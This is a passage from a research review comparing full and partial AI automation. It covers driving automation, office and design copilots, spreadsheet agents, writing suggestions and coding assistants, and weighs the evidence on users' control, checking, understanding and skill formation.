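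For now, it seems safest to treat the trade-off as a risk that designers should test for in each product. Nobody has shown that it holds for every kind of work, and the best-known counterexample didn't cover what happens when the support system itself goes wrong.

### Drivers who look away

Research on cars covers far more people and tests the earlier part of the chain. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies with a total of 1,482 participants. Each study compared manual driving with SAE level 2 automation, which the driver has to supervise. Nineteen of the studies took place on real roads and 22 in simulators.

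Unlike the 2014 team, Vasta and Biondi could use the sizes of the effects. They expressed each difference in standard deviations, a measure of how much results normally vary. On this scale, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| Measure | Difference with automation on | How firm the result is |
|---|---|---|
| Mental workload | 0.04 lower | Not significant, with signs of unpublished studies |
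| Looking away from the road | 0.51 more | Significant, with no sign of unpublished studies |
| Side tasks, such as texting | 0.28 more | Significant overall, but only because of three simulator samples |

The difference in side tasks was 0.76 in simulators but only 0.11, and not significant, on real roads, perhaps because texting in a simulator puts no one in danger. The increase in looking away, however, didn't differ significantly between simulators and real roads.

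These results support the link between automation and less checking. Drivers' workload was about the same with automation as without it, so the results don't support the idea that supervising is restful. But when drivers had a side task in both conditions, they rated manual driving as clearly more demanding, by 0.58. Automation may therefore feel most helpful to people who are trying to do something else at the same time, which is also when complacency is most common.

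Drivers who look away more don't necessarily look away too much. The US guidelines that Vasta and Biondi cite set limits of two seconds for a single glance and 12 seconds in total for a task. The meta-analysis reports an average difference in standard deviations, which doesn't show how many drivers exceeded those limits. It also doesn't cover how drivers take over from the automation, because it excluded studies that looked only at that.

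People may check automation less as they gain experience with it. In one of the road studies, there was no overall difference in side tasks, but drivers who were already used to such systems did more of them with the automation on. This fits the idea that people relax as a machine proves reliable, although drivers who own such cars may differ from other drivers in other ways. A short experiment with beginners could therefore overestimate how much people will check after a year.

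### Work that can wait

Office users can usually pause the work and undo mistakes, so being slow to take over from the automation is mostly a nuisance for them and only occasionally a danger.

The −.34 from the 2014 meta-analysis is a poor guide to office work because it describes what happened when automation broke down completely and people had to resume the task by hand. An office assistant that stops responding is easy to notice, and the work can usually wait until it is running again. The more common problem is an assistant that keeps working but gets something wrong.

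The meta-analysis covered that problem under situation awareness, which it counted as poor if people followed wrong advice or missed a problem because the machine hadn't flagged it. The −.29 is therefore closer to the risk an office user faces. But it is one of the weaker results, and it combines these errors with people's answers to questions about the task, so it can't show how many more mistakes a user would miss.

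Automation errors may be harder to notice in office work than in the settings where researchers first studied the problem. A driver can see the car drifting out of its lane, and a stuck relief valve affects pressure and temperature readings in the control room. An error in a spreadsheet can go unnoticed for months while other people build on it.

Whether more automation saves time overall can depend on whether users notice its errors. Suppose it saves four minutes on each chart that comes out right, and one chart in 100 comes out wrong. The expected saving is 0.99 × 4 = 3.96 minutes per chart. If a wrong chart wastes an average of L minutes, the expected loss is 0.01 × L minutes per chart. The extra automation saves time overall as long as L is less than 396 minutes, or about six and a half hours.

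Now suppose that a wrong chart costs ten minutes if the user notices it before sending it, and 40 hours if she doesn't, because the company orders the wrong stock. If q is the proportion of wrong charts that she notices, then

L = 10q + 2,400 × (1 − q)

and L is below 396 only if q is above about 84%. If she notices fewer than that, the company would be better off without the extra automation, even though it works 99 times in 100. All of these figures are invented, but the pattern is general: undo makes the errors that people notice cheap, so most of the remaining cost comes from the ones they don't.

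The same calculation shows why complacency isn't always a reason to automate less. If only one chart in 1,000 were wrong, the extra automation would be worthwhile even if she never noticed an error, because L could be as high as 3,996 minutes and an unnoticed error costs only 2,400. It would not be worthwhile if a single error could ruin the company. Reliability also has to be measured on her own kind of task, because an assistant that nearly always sorts correctly may still often guess wrong about what "best-selling" means.

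The finding about choosing actions probably applies in part to AI tools that support decisions. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke argue in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* that tools meant to support a decision often end up automating it unintentionally, and that the person then risks becoming a passive supervisor who reflects and learns less. They don't test this, but their argument fits what Endsley and Kiris found when people received answers instead of working them out.

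For the orders sheet, this suggests letting the assistant total both units and sales value, and having the user choose which to chart. The choice takes a few seconds and makes her look at the two rankings, where she may notice that a product is missing. The −.90 is based on few experiments, so a designer should treat this step as a low-effort precaution and test whether it works. The same precaution would be hard to justify if the choice took the user half an hour.

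Office work loses some of its advantages when an assistant sends emails or pays invoices, because this brings back some of the time pressure of a control room. Even with time to pause, the user may lack the skill to correct a mistake. If she hasn't totalled the orders by hand for two years, she may stop the assistant promptly and see that the chart looks odd, but still be unable to tell what the right one would look like. Programmers who rely on assistants may lose skill in the same way. Bainbridge's argument implies that some regular practice at the task would help, but this is hard to keep up when the assistant could finish in ten seconds.

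## Full and partial automation in office, design and writing software

Khurana and colleagues had 20 people use two copilots in Google Sheets and in Figma, a program for designing web pages and app screens. One copilot tried to do the whole task, while the other automated trivial steps and guided the user through the rest. The study provides more direct evidence about people who make charts and web pages than research on reactors and cars does.

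The full copilot, AutoCopilot, used the language model GPT-4 to identify what the user wanted and the necessary details, such as "column C" and "40". It then looked for a matching script in a prepared collection and ran it immediately. If it found no match, it showed an error message. The user could ask follow-up questions and get short text answers.

GuidedCopilot answered with step-by-step instructions and pictures of the relevant buttons and menus. If a step matched one of 25 repetitive operations in that program, such as sorting a table, the user could click a button to have the copilot do it. She could first correct the details that the model had extracted from her request.

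On the ten-level scale, the full copilot was at about level 7 for the whole task, because it acted and then showed the result. The guided copilot was at about level 5 for the steps it offered to do and level 4 for the steps it only recommended.

Each person did one task with each copilot in each program. One Sheets task was to make a pink chart of regional sales for the five best-selling products. The other was to colour quantities over 40 and fill in product names from a second sheet. The Figma tasks were to build a login page that led to a product page and to build an interactive project timeline. About half of the participants used spreadsheets often, but none had used Figma before.

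### More steps done, fewer wrong turns

Khurana and colleagues measured completion as the share of the steps on their list that a person finished, and accuracy as how correctly the person did the finished steps.

| Measure | Program | Full copilot | Guided copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average completion | Sheets | 35.0% | 88.5% |
| Average completion | Figma | 20.0% | 55.0% |
| Average accuracy | Sheets | 12% | 82% |
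| Average accuracy | Figma | 5% | 40% |
| People who finished | Sheets | 0 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| People who finished | Figma | 0 of 20 | 6 of 20 |

Most people also felt more in control with the guided copilot (18 of the 20 in Sheets and 16 in Figma). Several called full automation in Figma "a gamble". In Sheets, 13 people complained that they couldn't tell whether the full copilot had done a complex task correctly.

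People made 192 trial-and-error attempts with the full copilot and 89 with the guided one. About 75% of the attempts with the full copilot (144) involved undoing something it had done wrong, compared with about 15% (13) with the guided copilot. More than half of the attempts with the guided copilot were improvements, such as resizing a shape or changing a colour.

Six people gave up on the full copilot, but six others, mainly men who worked in computer science, preferred it and said it saved time. They were comfortable fixing a page template in Figma, which they found easier than dealing with complicated formulas in Sheets. One said he didn't care how to make shapes and just wanted the work done. A participant over 55 also liked full automation, having little patience for experimenting.

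The guided copilot seemed to teach people more. Sixteen said it helped them learn the steps, and half used what they had learned about Figma in a later task. Eleven felt dependent on the full copilot and doubted that they could do a similar task alone.

### A full copilot that couldn't do the tasks

People worked better and felt more in control at the lower level of automation, but this may be partly because the full copilot was much less reliable. Khurana and colleagues had built it to fail at times, as they thought commercial copilots did. It had trouble when a request combined several intentions or details, because it looked for a single script to match the whole request. The researchers had also chosen tasks that needed several stages of help, so the copilot was likely to fail on the tasks people had to do.

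The full copilot had almost no routine performance to measure, so the experiment is a poor test of the routine-failure trade-off. It also provides little evidence about errors that are hard to notice, because mistakes such as colouring the whole sheet were obvious.

The guided copilot also differed in having pictures and instructions, running on a newer model (GPT-4o) and using a different method to search the software's documentation. Khurana and colleagues gave both copilots the same documentation and checked their answers, but deliberately didn't test the features separately because they wanted to compare realistic products. The study therefore can't show whether people benefited from doing more of the work themselves or from better instructions. A fully automated copilot that also explained its steps with pictures might have taught them just as much.

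The scoring may also have favoured guidance. For the task with quantities over 40, the scoring list required conditional formatting and a lookup formula, which are the features a good set of instructions would recommend. A script that coloured the right cells directly would have produced the same visual result but could have lost marks. This strictness is defensible because a formatting rule, unlike a fixed colour, updates when the data changes.

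Khurana and colleagues' statistics contain a mistake, though probably a harmless one. They report paired tests, which use the difference between each person's two scores. With 20 people, such a test has 20 − 1 = 19 degrees of freedom, a measure of how much independent information it uses, but the paper reports values from 30.7 to 37.9. Those would fit a test that treats the scores as coming from two separate groups of 20, which has at most 20 + 20 − 2 = 38 degrees of freedom.

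The result for completion in Sheets is clear without the test. The highest score with the full copilot was 50% and the lowest with the guided copilot was 70%, so everyone did better with guidance. If the copilots had been equally good, the chance of all 20 people doing better with the same one would have been 2 × (1/2)²⁰, or about one in 500,000. This argument doesn't apply to Figma, where the scores overlap, but the average difference there is still large.

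How much the result says about current assistants depends on how much more reliable they are. Suppose a task takes eight minutes with guidance. A full copilot takes one minute to run and check, but after a failure the user spends four minutes undoing the damage and then eight following the guide. If r is the probability that the full copilot succeeds, the expected time is

1 + 12 × (1 − r) minutes.

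A full copilot that always fails takes 13 minutes, which is longer than guidance takes. The two take the same time when the copilot's success rate, r, is about 42%, and at 90% the copilot takes 2.2 minutes. These figures are invented and assume that the user notices every failure, but they show how a better model could reverse the result for completion time even if the level of automation stayed the same.

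Models have improved greatly since 2024, though a product's reliability also depends on how it uses the model. *Mind the Gap* (2026) tested leading models on an office proficiency exam. When a model had to write a program for a long task in one attempt, most of the programs crashed and produced nothing. The paper recommends letting the model see the result of each operation before it continues, as agents generally do.

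Khurana and colleagues give good evidence that guidance is better than full automation that can't do the job, but only weak evidence about which people would choose if both worked. Six of the 20 participants preferred the full copilot even though nobody finished a task with it, so a reliable version would probably have attracted more. The concern about learning is more likely to remain with a reliable version, since a copilot that always succeeded would give people even less reason to learn the steps.

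### Familiarity, type of task and wanting to learn

Some people had found the guided copilot's instructions too detailed, while others couldn't match its pictures to the screen. Khurana and colleagues therefore tried two improvements with ten new people, who added a moon and its reflection to a scene in Adobe Photoshop. One played short clips inside the program to show where to click next, and the other skipped instructions for steps the user had already done.

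A researcher secretly played the part of the software, watching each person's progress, choosing the next clip or instruction, and carrying out any step the person asked to automate. All ten people found the clips helpful. The four experienced Photoshop users liked being able to skip steps, and beginners liked being able to move back and forth between steps. This suggests people would welcome a copilot that always tracked their progress correctly, but a real one would sometimes get it wrong. The study also didn't include a fully automated version for comparison.

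From both studies, Khurana and colleagues derived three factors for choosing a level of automation.

| Factor | More guidance if the user | More automation if the user |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | is new to the software | knows the software well |
| Type of task | faces complex decisions, debugging or creative work | faces simple, repetitive work |
| Intent | wants to learn the software | mainly wants to save time |

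For experienced users, they also recommend guidance that adapts to what the person has already done.

These factors are plausible, but closer to hypotheses than findings. Guidance raised completion by 35 percentage points in Figma and 53.5 in Sheets, although everyone was new to Figma and should have benefited more there. This doesn't refute the idea that guidance helps more in unfamiliar software, because the tasks differed in difficulty and the proportional gains were similar, at a little under three times in Figma and about two and a half times in Sheets. The role of task type is also uncertain, because the people who liked full automation found it more useful for visual design than for formulas.

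Intent is probably the most useful of the three because it determines what counts as success. A user who makes one chart a year may be happy to learn nothing from it, while a trainee accountant may need to learn every step. Nobody in the study was given either goal, so it would be worth repeating the experiment with half of the participants told to learn the program and half told only to finish the task.

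### When both versions can do the work

Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, came closer to separating how an assistant works from how well it works. They built an Excel agent called Pista that paused whenever it changed data or formulas, or made a choice that would affect later steps. At each pause it explained what it had done and showed the formula. The user could ask a question, correct that step, or try a different approach while keeping the original. The researchers compared Pista with the same agent without these features, which did the whole task in one pass and then summarised its changes.

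Sixteen people used both versions on financial spreadsheets. On average, they completed 53% of the subtasks with Pista and 50% with the one-pass agent. These averages are close, but scores varied so much that the true difference could be 20 percentage points in either direction.

People felt more in control with Pista, and 12 of the 16 felt more ownership of the result. They also explained the agent's work more fully, making an average of 4.38 relevant points compared with 2.94. This is better evidence of understanding than a rating, but they could have been repeating explanations that Pista had just shown them. The score also didn't test whether they could predict what the spreadsheet would do next.

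The evidence on correcting errors is weaker. People detected an average of 2.12 problems when using Pista and 1.75 when using the other version, but the count includes problems that Pista pointed out. One participant reported feeling less need to check thoroughly because they trusted Pista more. If that reaction is common, being able to inspect every step could make people check the steps less carefully.

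Sabouri and colleagues changed several features at once, so they can't say whether the pauses mattered more than the explanations. Still, their result suggests that partial automation can make people feel more in control even when it doesn't improve the work. Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*. People preferred an Excel agent with an added planning step, but their finished workbooks were much the same.

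*Task-State Governance* (2026) reports an even stricter comparison, in which 37 people worked with an agent that operated a computer. The agent replayed the same actions in both versions, so its performance couldn't differ, but one version also let people return to an earlier state. With that version, average ratings of overall control rose from 4.35 to 5.35, and people also felt more able to influence the agent. People can therefore feel more in control without the machine doing less. The ratings don't show whether people would choose the right moment to go back.

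Users also have to understand the controls. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) describes people who saw a commercial agent's "Take Over" option while it was making slides and thought they had to make the slides themselves. They only needed to sign in and then hand control back. More generally, users were unsure how to steer these agents during a task or recover from the agents' errors.

*The New Social Image* (2026) separately varied how competent and how proactive a workplace AI was. When the AI was less proactive, people felt more capable and felt more strongly that the work was theirs. They also felt more accountable, but only if the AI was competent. An experiment that uses only an unreliable assistant could therefore miss the effect on accountability.

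### Receiving an analysis or building it

Partial automation doesn't always make people feel more in control. Ma, Jazmati and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT, what am I missing?*, had 800 people prepare for a negotiation over food aid to a refugee camp. They had 15 minutes to read 15 documents, and then answered questions about each side's goals, limits and possible agreements. There were four versions of the software:

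- **No AI:** people read the documents and took notes.
- **Chat:** they could also question an assistant that had read the documents.
- **Finished analysis:** the AI had already filled in a professional negotiation framework, and people could check its sources or ask for revisions.
- **Shared analysis:** the framework started empty and filled up as people talked to the AI, and they could accept or reject later changes.

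The comparison between the finished and shared analyses is the most relevant to automation, because both used the same framework. People who built the analysis with the AI covered 3.19 percentage points more of what experts expected, but this difference was not quite statistically significant (p = .06). They also asked the AI for a wider range of analysis and reported slightly less effort (6.17 versus 6.55 on a seven-point scale). Absorbing a complete analysis in 15 minutes may be harder than developing one a piece at a time.

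All four groups felt about equally in control of their decisions, with averages between 5.04 and 5.12. But participants felt less ownership with AI than without it, and less with either form of the framework than with chat. Building the analysis with the AI didn't noticeably restore their sense of ownership. People can apparently feel that they chose how to prepare without feeling that the result is their own work.

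The large sample makes these results more precise than those of the spreadsheet studies, but the final analysis included only 800 of the 1,712 people who entered the study. About 55% of those assigned to chat completed the study, compared with 45% of those assigned to either version of the framework. The people who stayed may have differed between groups in ways the researchers didn't measure. The study scored preparation, so it can't show who would have negotiated better.

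### A sentence or a paragraph at a time

Writing tools let researchers vary how much the machine contributes while changing little else. In an early experiment, Dhillon, Molaei and colleagues (*Shaping Human-AI Collaboration*, 2024) asked 131 people to write three argumentative essays each: one without AI, one with suggestions for the next sentence and one with suggestions for the next paragraph. Writers could press a key to see up to five suggestions from GPT-3, then pick one, edit it or reject them all.

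Both kinds of suggestion were at level 3 on the ten-level scale, since the machine offered a few options and the writer chose. They differed in how much text each choice covered. The comparison is therefore cleaner than one between two differently built copilots, but it is better evidence about the effect of the size of the machine's contribution than about the effect of who had authority over it.

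The table shows the differences from writing without AI.

| Measure | Sentence suggestions | Paragraph suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Essay quality, out of 7 | 0.29 lower | 0.18 higher |
| Sense of ownership, out of 20 | 3.66 lower | 5.65 lower |
| Satisfaction, out of 20 | 2.14 lower | 1.89 lower |
| Influence of the AI on the writer's opinion, out of 20 | 5.07 higher | 5.91 higher |
| Writing speed | No clear difference | Roughly a fifth faster |

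More automation didn't steadily improve the essays. Dhillon and colleagues propose that sentence suggestions kept interrupting people without helping them organise the argument, whereas a paragraph gave them a structure to work with. Paragraph suggestions most helped people who didn't write regularly, raising their scores by 0.53. Professional writers didn't benefit significantly, but the study had only about seven of them.

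People felt less ownership partly because a machine had written some of the essay. They rated their ownership of essays they wrote without help at more than 19 out of 20, and it would be strange if they rated the assisted essays just as high. Their lower satisfaction is harder to explain this way, especially for paragraph suggestions, which made the essays better.

Dhillon and colleagues also found that quality dropped when people went from paragraph suggestions to writing alone, which they interpreted as a sign of over-reliance. The order of the essays makes this hard to establish, because everyone wrote the unaided essay either first or immediately after the one with paragraph suggestions. The drop could mean only that the suggestions had been helping. To show that the suggestions left people less able to write alone, the researchers would have needed a comparison group that wrote an unaided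 essay at the same stage without having had paragraph suggestions.

This experiment ran in 2023, and a current model would write much better sentences and paragraphs than GPT-3, so the difference in quality between the two kinds of suggestion may be out of date. The effect on ownership seems less likely to depend on the model, because the user still didn't write the suggested text, even if it is better. *Content-Driven Local Response* (2025) describes a similar pattern in email, where Fu and colleagues found that drafts of whole messages were faster to use, while sentence suggestions left people with a greater sense of agency and led to more original writing. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) points out that ownership also depends on how much the user directs, edits and integrates the suggestions.

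### Thinking before the assistant writes

A tool can also start at a low level of automation and move to a higher one once the user has done some thinking. *Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 398 people who wrote essays about the four-day working week. One group had an ordinary chatbot from the start. A second group began with a tutor-like chatbot that restricted direct writing help, and its members could switch to the ordinary one after stating a position and at least one supporting argument. A third group wrote without AI.

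Having to start the argument themselves made people spend longer on the essay (28.0 minutes, compared with 23.3 for those with the ordinary chatbot) and report more effort. On average, text copied word for word from the AI made up 27% of their essays, compared with 47% in the ordinary chatbot group. Many showed little interest in the extra automation, as only 46 of the 98 people who unlocked the ordinary chatbot sent it a request.

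They didn't report significantly more control or ownership, although the difference in felt control was in the expected direction (p = .085). By contrast, the Pista and checkpoint studies, where people could intervene directly in an agent's ongoing work, found clear increases. Felt control may depend more on being able to change the machine's work than on having to contribute before it starts. The studies used different tasks and questions, so this is only a possible explanation.

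After writing, everyone judged eight AI-written passages based on the same sources, without help from AI. Half the passages contained either misreported evidence or a conclusion that the evidence didn't support. People who had started their own argument finished in 17.4 minutes, while those who had used the ordinary chatbot took 22.2. The two groups were about equally accurate. Su and colleagues suggest that the early effort gave the faster group a better understanding of the material.

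That explanation doesn't easily account for the people who wrote the whole essay without AI. They had presumably thought for themselves too, yet they took 21.0 minutes to judge the passages. They had also spent the least time writing, so perhaps time with the material mattered more than who wrote the text. A fourth group received the ordinary chatbot after a delay, regardless of what they had written, and took 20.3 minutes, which suggests that the delay alone didn't produce the benefit. But Su and colleagues recruited that group later, and 34 of its 94 members submitted their essays without having received the chatbot.

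The time saved is useful, but there was no detectable improvement in finding errors. Across all four groups, people flagged only 779 of 1,592 flawed passages (49%), even though they had the sources and no enforced time limit.

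## What programmers understand and learn when an assistant writes the code

Users can check code by running it, which they can't do with an essay. Suppose the owner of the orders sheet asks an assistant for a program that draws the monthly chart of best-selling products. She runs it on September's orders and gets a correct chart, but she may still be unable to explain why the program skips some rows. If a colleague renames a column in October and the program crashes, she may also need the assistant to repair it.

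Teachers and employers have long treated working code as a sign of understanding, because someone who had written a program by hand could probably explain and repair it. Working code is much weaker evidence of those abilities when the programmer used an assistant.

### A copilot compared with an agent

Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Code with Me or for Me?*, compared GitHub Copilot with OpenHands, an open-source agent. Copilot suggested code as people typed and answered requests in a chat panel. OpenHands could plan, edit files, run commands and revise its own work. The 20 participants were students who used Copilot at least once a week and had never used a coding agent. They spent 40 minutes with each tool, in random order, and each person did the same type of task with both:

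- **Research and analysis**, such as collecting at least 50 house sales in a Hawaiian town and analysing the prices.
- **Adding a feature**, such as a dark mode for Matplotlib, a library of code for drawing charts.
- **Fixing a bug**, such as making an astronomy library accept commands in lower case.

People produced correct code 25% of the time with Copilot and 60% of the time with the agent (p = .02), which is consistent with 5 and 12 successes among the 20 people. The success rate more than doubled, rising by 35 percentage points, though Chen and colleagues call this a 35% increase.

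Participants who succeeded spent an average of 25.1 minutes of their own time with Copilot and 12.5 with the agent (p = .01). The agent figure counts only the time between its turns, when users were reading its output and writing the next message. Including the agent's working time, the average was 27.9 minutes. The job therefore took about as long with either tool, but the agent left users free for more than half of it. That time is useful only if they have something else to do, and one participant complained of just sitting there.

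The comparison of effort is less reliable than the comparison of correctness. Few people succeeded with Copilot, and none did on the research tasks, so the two effort averages cover different people and different tasks.

Participants also compared the tools directly. In the table, 5 would strongly favour the agent and 1 would strongly favour Copilot.

| What people compared | Result |
|---|---|
| Ability to accomplish new tasks | Favoured the agent (average 4.25, p = .0013) |
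| Mental effort | Lower with the agent (average 3.95, p = .0006) |
| Speed | No clear difference (p = .09) |
| Staying "in the flow" | No clear difference (p = .39) |
| Satisfaction | No clear difference (p = .26) |
| Understanding the output | Leaned towards Copilot (average 2.45, p = .07) |

People accomplished more with less effort, but they weren't clearly more satisfied and leaned towards staying with Copilot (p = .04). The result for understanding is only suggestive, since just over half (55%) said they understood Copilot's output better and Chen and colleagues didn't test whether they did.

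### What the agent took over

Both tools wrote most of the first draft. Participants generally pasted the task description into the chat, even with Copilot, so the agent's main contribution came before and after drafting.

Before running a program, Copilot users had to install the right version of the programming language and the right libraries themselves, which took one person about eight minutes. The agent did this with hardly any instruction. Copilot users also ran the code themselves and brought any error messages back to the chat, while agent users tended to ask the agent to run the code, explain its changes and fix what had failed.

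Users still had to specify the task and judge whether the result was what they wanted. With the agent, they did more of that judging after the work was done. One person asked the agent whether it had deleted most of the functions in a file, and if so why. Another expected a simple solution and got ten files of more than 1,000 lines each.

Setup and debugging are tedious, but they show programmers how the parts of a program depend on each other. When an assistant takes over this work, programmers lose that way of learning. One Copilot user said that bad code and errors were what helped them understand the changes.

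The tools differed in more than autonomy, which makes it hard to say what caused the results:

- **Workplace.** People used Copilot in their own editor but used OpenHands through a web application that the researchers had prepared. A copilot in an equally well-prepared workspace might have closed part of the gap.
- **Access to files.** The agent could search a whole project for relevant code, while some Copilot users had to supply more of the context themselves.
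- **Model.** OpenHands always used Claude Sonnet 3.7, while Copilot users could choose among several models of roughly similar ability.
- **Experience.** Everyone knew Copilot and nobody knew the agent, which may have lowered the agent's ratings for understanding and satisfaction.
- **Overlap.** Copilot's chat panel had its own agent mode, which proposed edits and commands for the user to accept, so the lower level of automation wasn't strictly a copilot.

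Three of the four researchers also worked for All Hands AI, the company that develops OpenHands, which is a reason to replicate the study independently. Their affiliation doesn't explain the unflattering survey results, though. The study ran in April and May 2025, and its success rates are out of date because agents have improved so much since then. Its findings on how users and agents divided the work probably apply better to current tools.

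### Code that its owner can't explain

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested understanding directly. They had 54 computer science students build a web version of noughts and crosses with a five-by-five board and two moves per turn. One group used an agent that edited their code, and the other used a chatbot that couldn't see the code and gave only short, generic examples, so those students had to write or adapt everything themselves. Both assistants used GPT-4.1, so this comparison is cleaner than the one between Copilot and OpenHands. However, the chatbot was deliberately more restricted than the ones people normally use.

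The agent group finished faster and met more of the requirements. The students then answered 12 questions about their own code without seeing it, apart from short extracts in some questions. The agent group did much worse on these questions, by more than 0.8 standard deviations.

Part of that gap is a difference in memory. Some questions asked students which of two equivalent pieces of code was in their program, and a person could get this wrong while understanding the program well. But agent users also did worse when asked what a piece of code was for. They did not do clearly worse when asked how a change to the code would affect the website, which is probably the question closest to planning a repair.

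Students who knew more about web programming built better websites with the chatbot. With the agent, novices and experts did about equally well, but the novices understood less of what they submitted, which an instructor could not have seen from the finished websites alone.

Some ways of using the agent were associated with better understanding. The seven students who accepted changes file by file averaged 78% on the questions, compared with 62% for the six who let changes through without clicking accept. Both groups were small, and the students who accepted file by file had also known more at the start. Even they scored below the chatbot group's average, so reviewing code may build less understanding than writing it.

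Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, similarly found that students who used ChatGPT wrote better code but remembered less about it. Their 55 first-year students wrote short C programs with either ChatGPT or web search. The ChatGPT group's code scored 89%, compared with 69% for the search group. On questions about the tasks and solutions, the ChatGPT group scored 41% and the search group 53%. Two days later the scores were 39% and 52%. Both groups had forgotten very little in between, so the ChatGPT group had apparently taken in less from the start.

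The result is less clear when people work on a large program that someone else wrote. Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025), in *Faster but Not Wiser*, asked 15 graduate students to add features to an unfamiliar program of nearly 4,000 lines. Copilot made them faster, and their code passed more tests, but they understood the existing program about equally well with and without it (p = .59). However, everyone worked without Copilot first, so they had already spent half an hour in the program before using it, which could have hidden a loss of understanding.

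Students who understood the program better looked over code right after writing it 4.7 times as often as students who understood it less well. This checking may have improved their understanding, or they may have known what to check because they already understood the program.

### Learning a new library

Understanding one program is different from learning a skill to use on the next. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied skill acquisition among 52 programmers, mostly professionals or freelancers, who were new to the Python library Trio. Trio helps with asynchronous programming, in which a program does other work while waiting for something, such as a download.

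Participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, with instructions and web search. Half of them, chosen at random, also had a chat assistant that could see their code and write a complete answer. Everyone then took a quiz without AI that tested whether they understood Trio's concepts, could read code that used it, and could find and diagnose errors.

The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it 67%, according to Anthropic, which supported the research. The paper gives a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. Either gap is fairly large (p = .01). The groups took about the same time on average, although four people without AI didn't finish the second task and everyone with AI did.

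The gap was largest for debugging. People without AI ran into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one for people with AI, and more of their errors came from misusing Trio itself. Shen and Tamkin think that people without AI learned to debug by resolving these errors. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't vary errors separately from access to AI.

This was a test of having a chat assistant against having none, so it doesn't compare two levels of automation directly. But the people with AI handed over very different amounts of the work. From the screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin identified six styles:

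| Style | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had the AI debug or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts, and wrote the code | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
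| Had the AI write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, slightly more than the group without AI, while the other 12 averaged about 33%. The styles may not have caused this difference. People chose their own, as *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out, and someone who already half understood the material could ask better questions. Dividing the styles by their scores also guarantees a contrast between the two halves. To test whether AI is harmless to people who ask it to explain things, a researcher would have to assign the styles at random.

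People who typed out the AI's code by hand, a popular remedy, took longer than those who pasted it and did no better on the quiz, so effort alone doesn't seem to be enough to improve understanding.

Other trials have been less discouraging. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reviews two experiments in which German university students practised Python with or without ChatGPT and then took a coding test unaided. The ChatGPT groups did slightly better (0.25 and 0.42 standard deviations), but neither difference was significant. In a trial with 211 people by Contractor and Reyes, access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among people who had used the assistant for explanations.

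The purpose of the work may explain some of this disagreement. The Python students were practising, whereas Shen and Tamkin told people to finish as fast as possible and paid them a flat fee. Workplaces often resemble the second situation, although an employee who expects to use a library for years has more reason to learn it.

None of these experiments shows that programmers lose skills over a career. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) makes this point about Shen and Tamkin's result, which covers about an hour of learning something new. Longer studies tend to measure something else. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed professional engineers twice, six months apart. The 95 who answered both times reported a modest shift towards checking code, but the surveys can't show whether they had become better or worse at checking it.

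### Finding faults without the assistant

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) came closer to testing repair. Each of the 35 participants, a mix of students, academics and professional developers, wrote one short Java program alone and one with a chat assistant. Both programs had to pass the researchers' tests. The researchers then planted four faults in each, such as a plus sign changed to a minus, and asked the participant to find them without using AI or running the code. Participants also looked for five faults in a program they had never seen.

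| Program | Faults found | Average time spent | Share of found faults that people spotted from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s | 59.3% |
| Written with the assistant | 80% | 2 min 33 s | 34.3% |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s | Not applicable |

Programmers knew the code they wrote with an assistant less well than code they wrote alone, but much better than a stranger's code. They evidently learned something from prompting, reading and testing. The more of the assistant's code they kept, the longer they took to find each fault.

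The assistant also cut the average programming time by about ten minutes, from 24 minutes 41 seconds to 14 minutes 31 seconds. Searching for faults took only 30 seconds longer, so a programmer could do about 20 such searches before losing the time saved. The increase in missed faults, from 11.5% to 20%, was a more serious drawback.

The experiment may underestimate the problem because participants had already seen a correct version of the program and could notice that something had changed. When an assistant makes its own mistake, the error is there from the start, so the user has no correct version to remember. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026), students fixed about 90% of deliberately planted bugs at the first attempt, a much higher rate than for bugs the AI produced naturally. The planted bugs were small changes to correct code, while the natural ones more often came from a mismatch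 with the task's requirements.

Balepur and colleagues also asked their students to extend their websites with new features, such as a reset button, using only the restricted chatbot. The agent group did not do much better, even though they started with more complete websites. After adjusting for the quality of the first website, the chatbot group did better. This adjusted result needs caution because the agent had raised that quality. A chatbot user with an excellent website was probably an unusually capable or persistent student, and the background quiz may not have fully captured those differences.

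The difficulty seems to come more from what the author knows about the code than from the code itself. In *Echoes of AI* (2025), an experiment with 151 participants, nearly all professional developers, some people wrote programs with or without AI assistants, and others then extended those programs without AI. The second group took about as long and produced code of similar quality whether or not the first group had used AI. They hadn't written the original programs, so they had no memory of them to draw on. Using an assistant may therefore do a company little harm if someone else would have maintained the code anyway, except that the original author will be less able to answer questions about it.

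### If the assistant can explain and repair its own work

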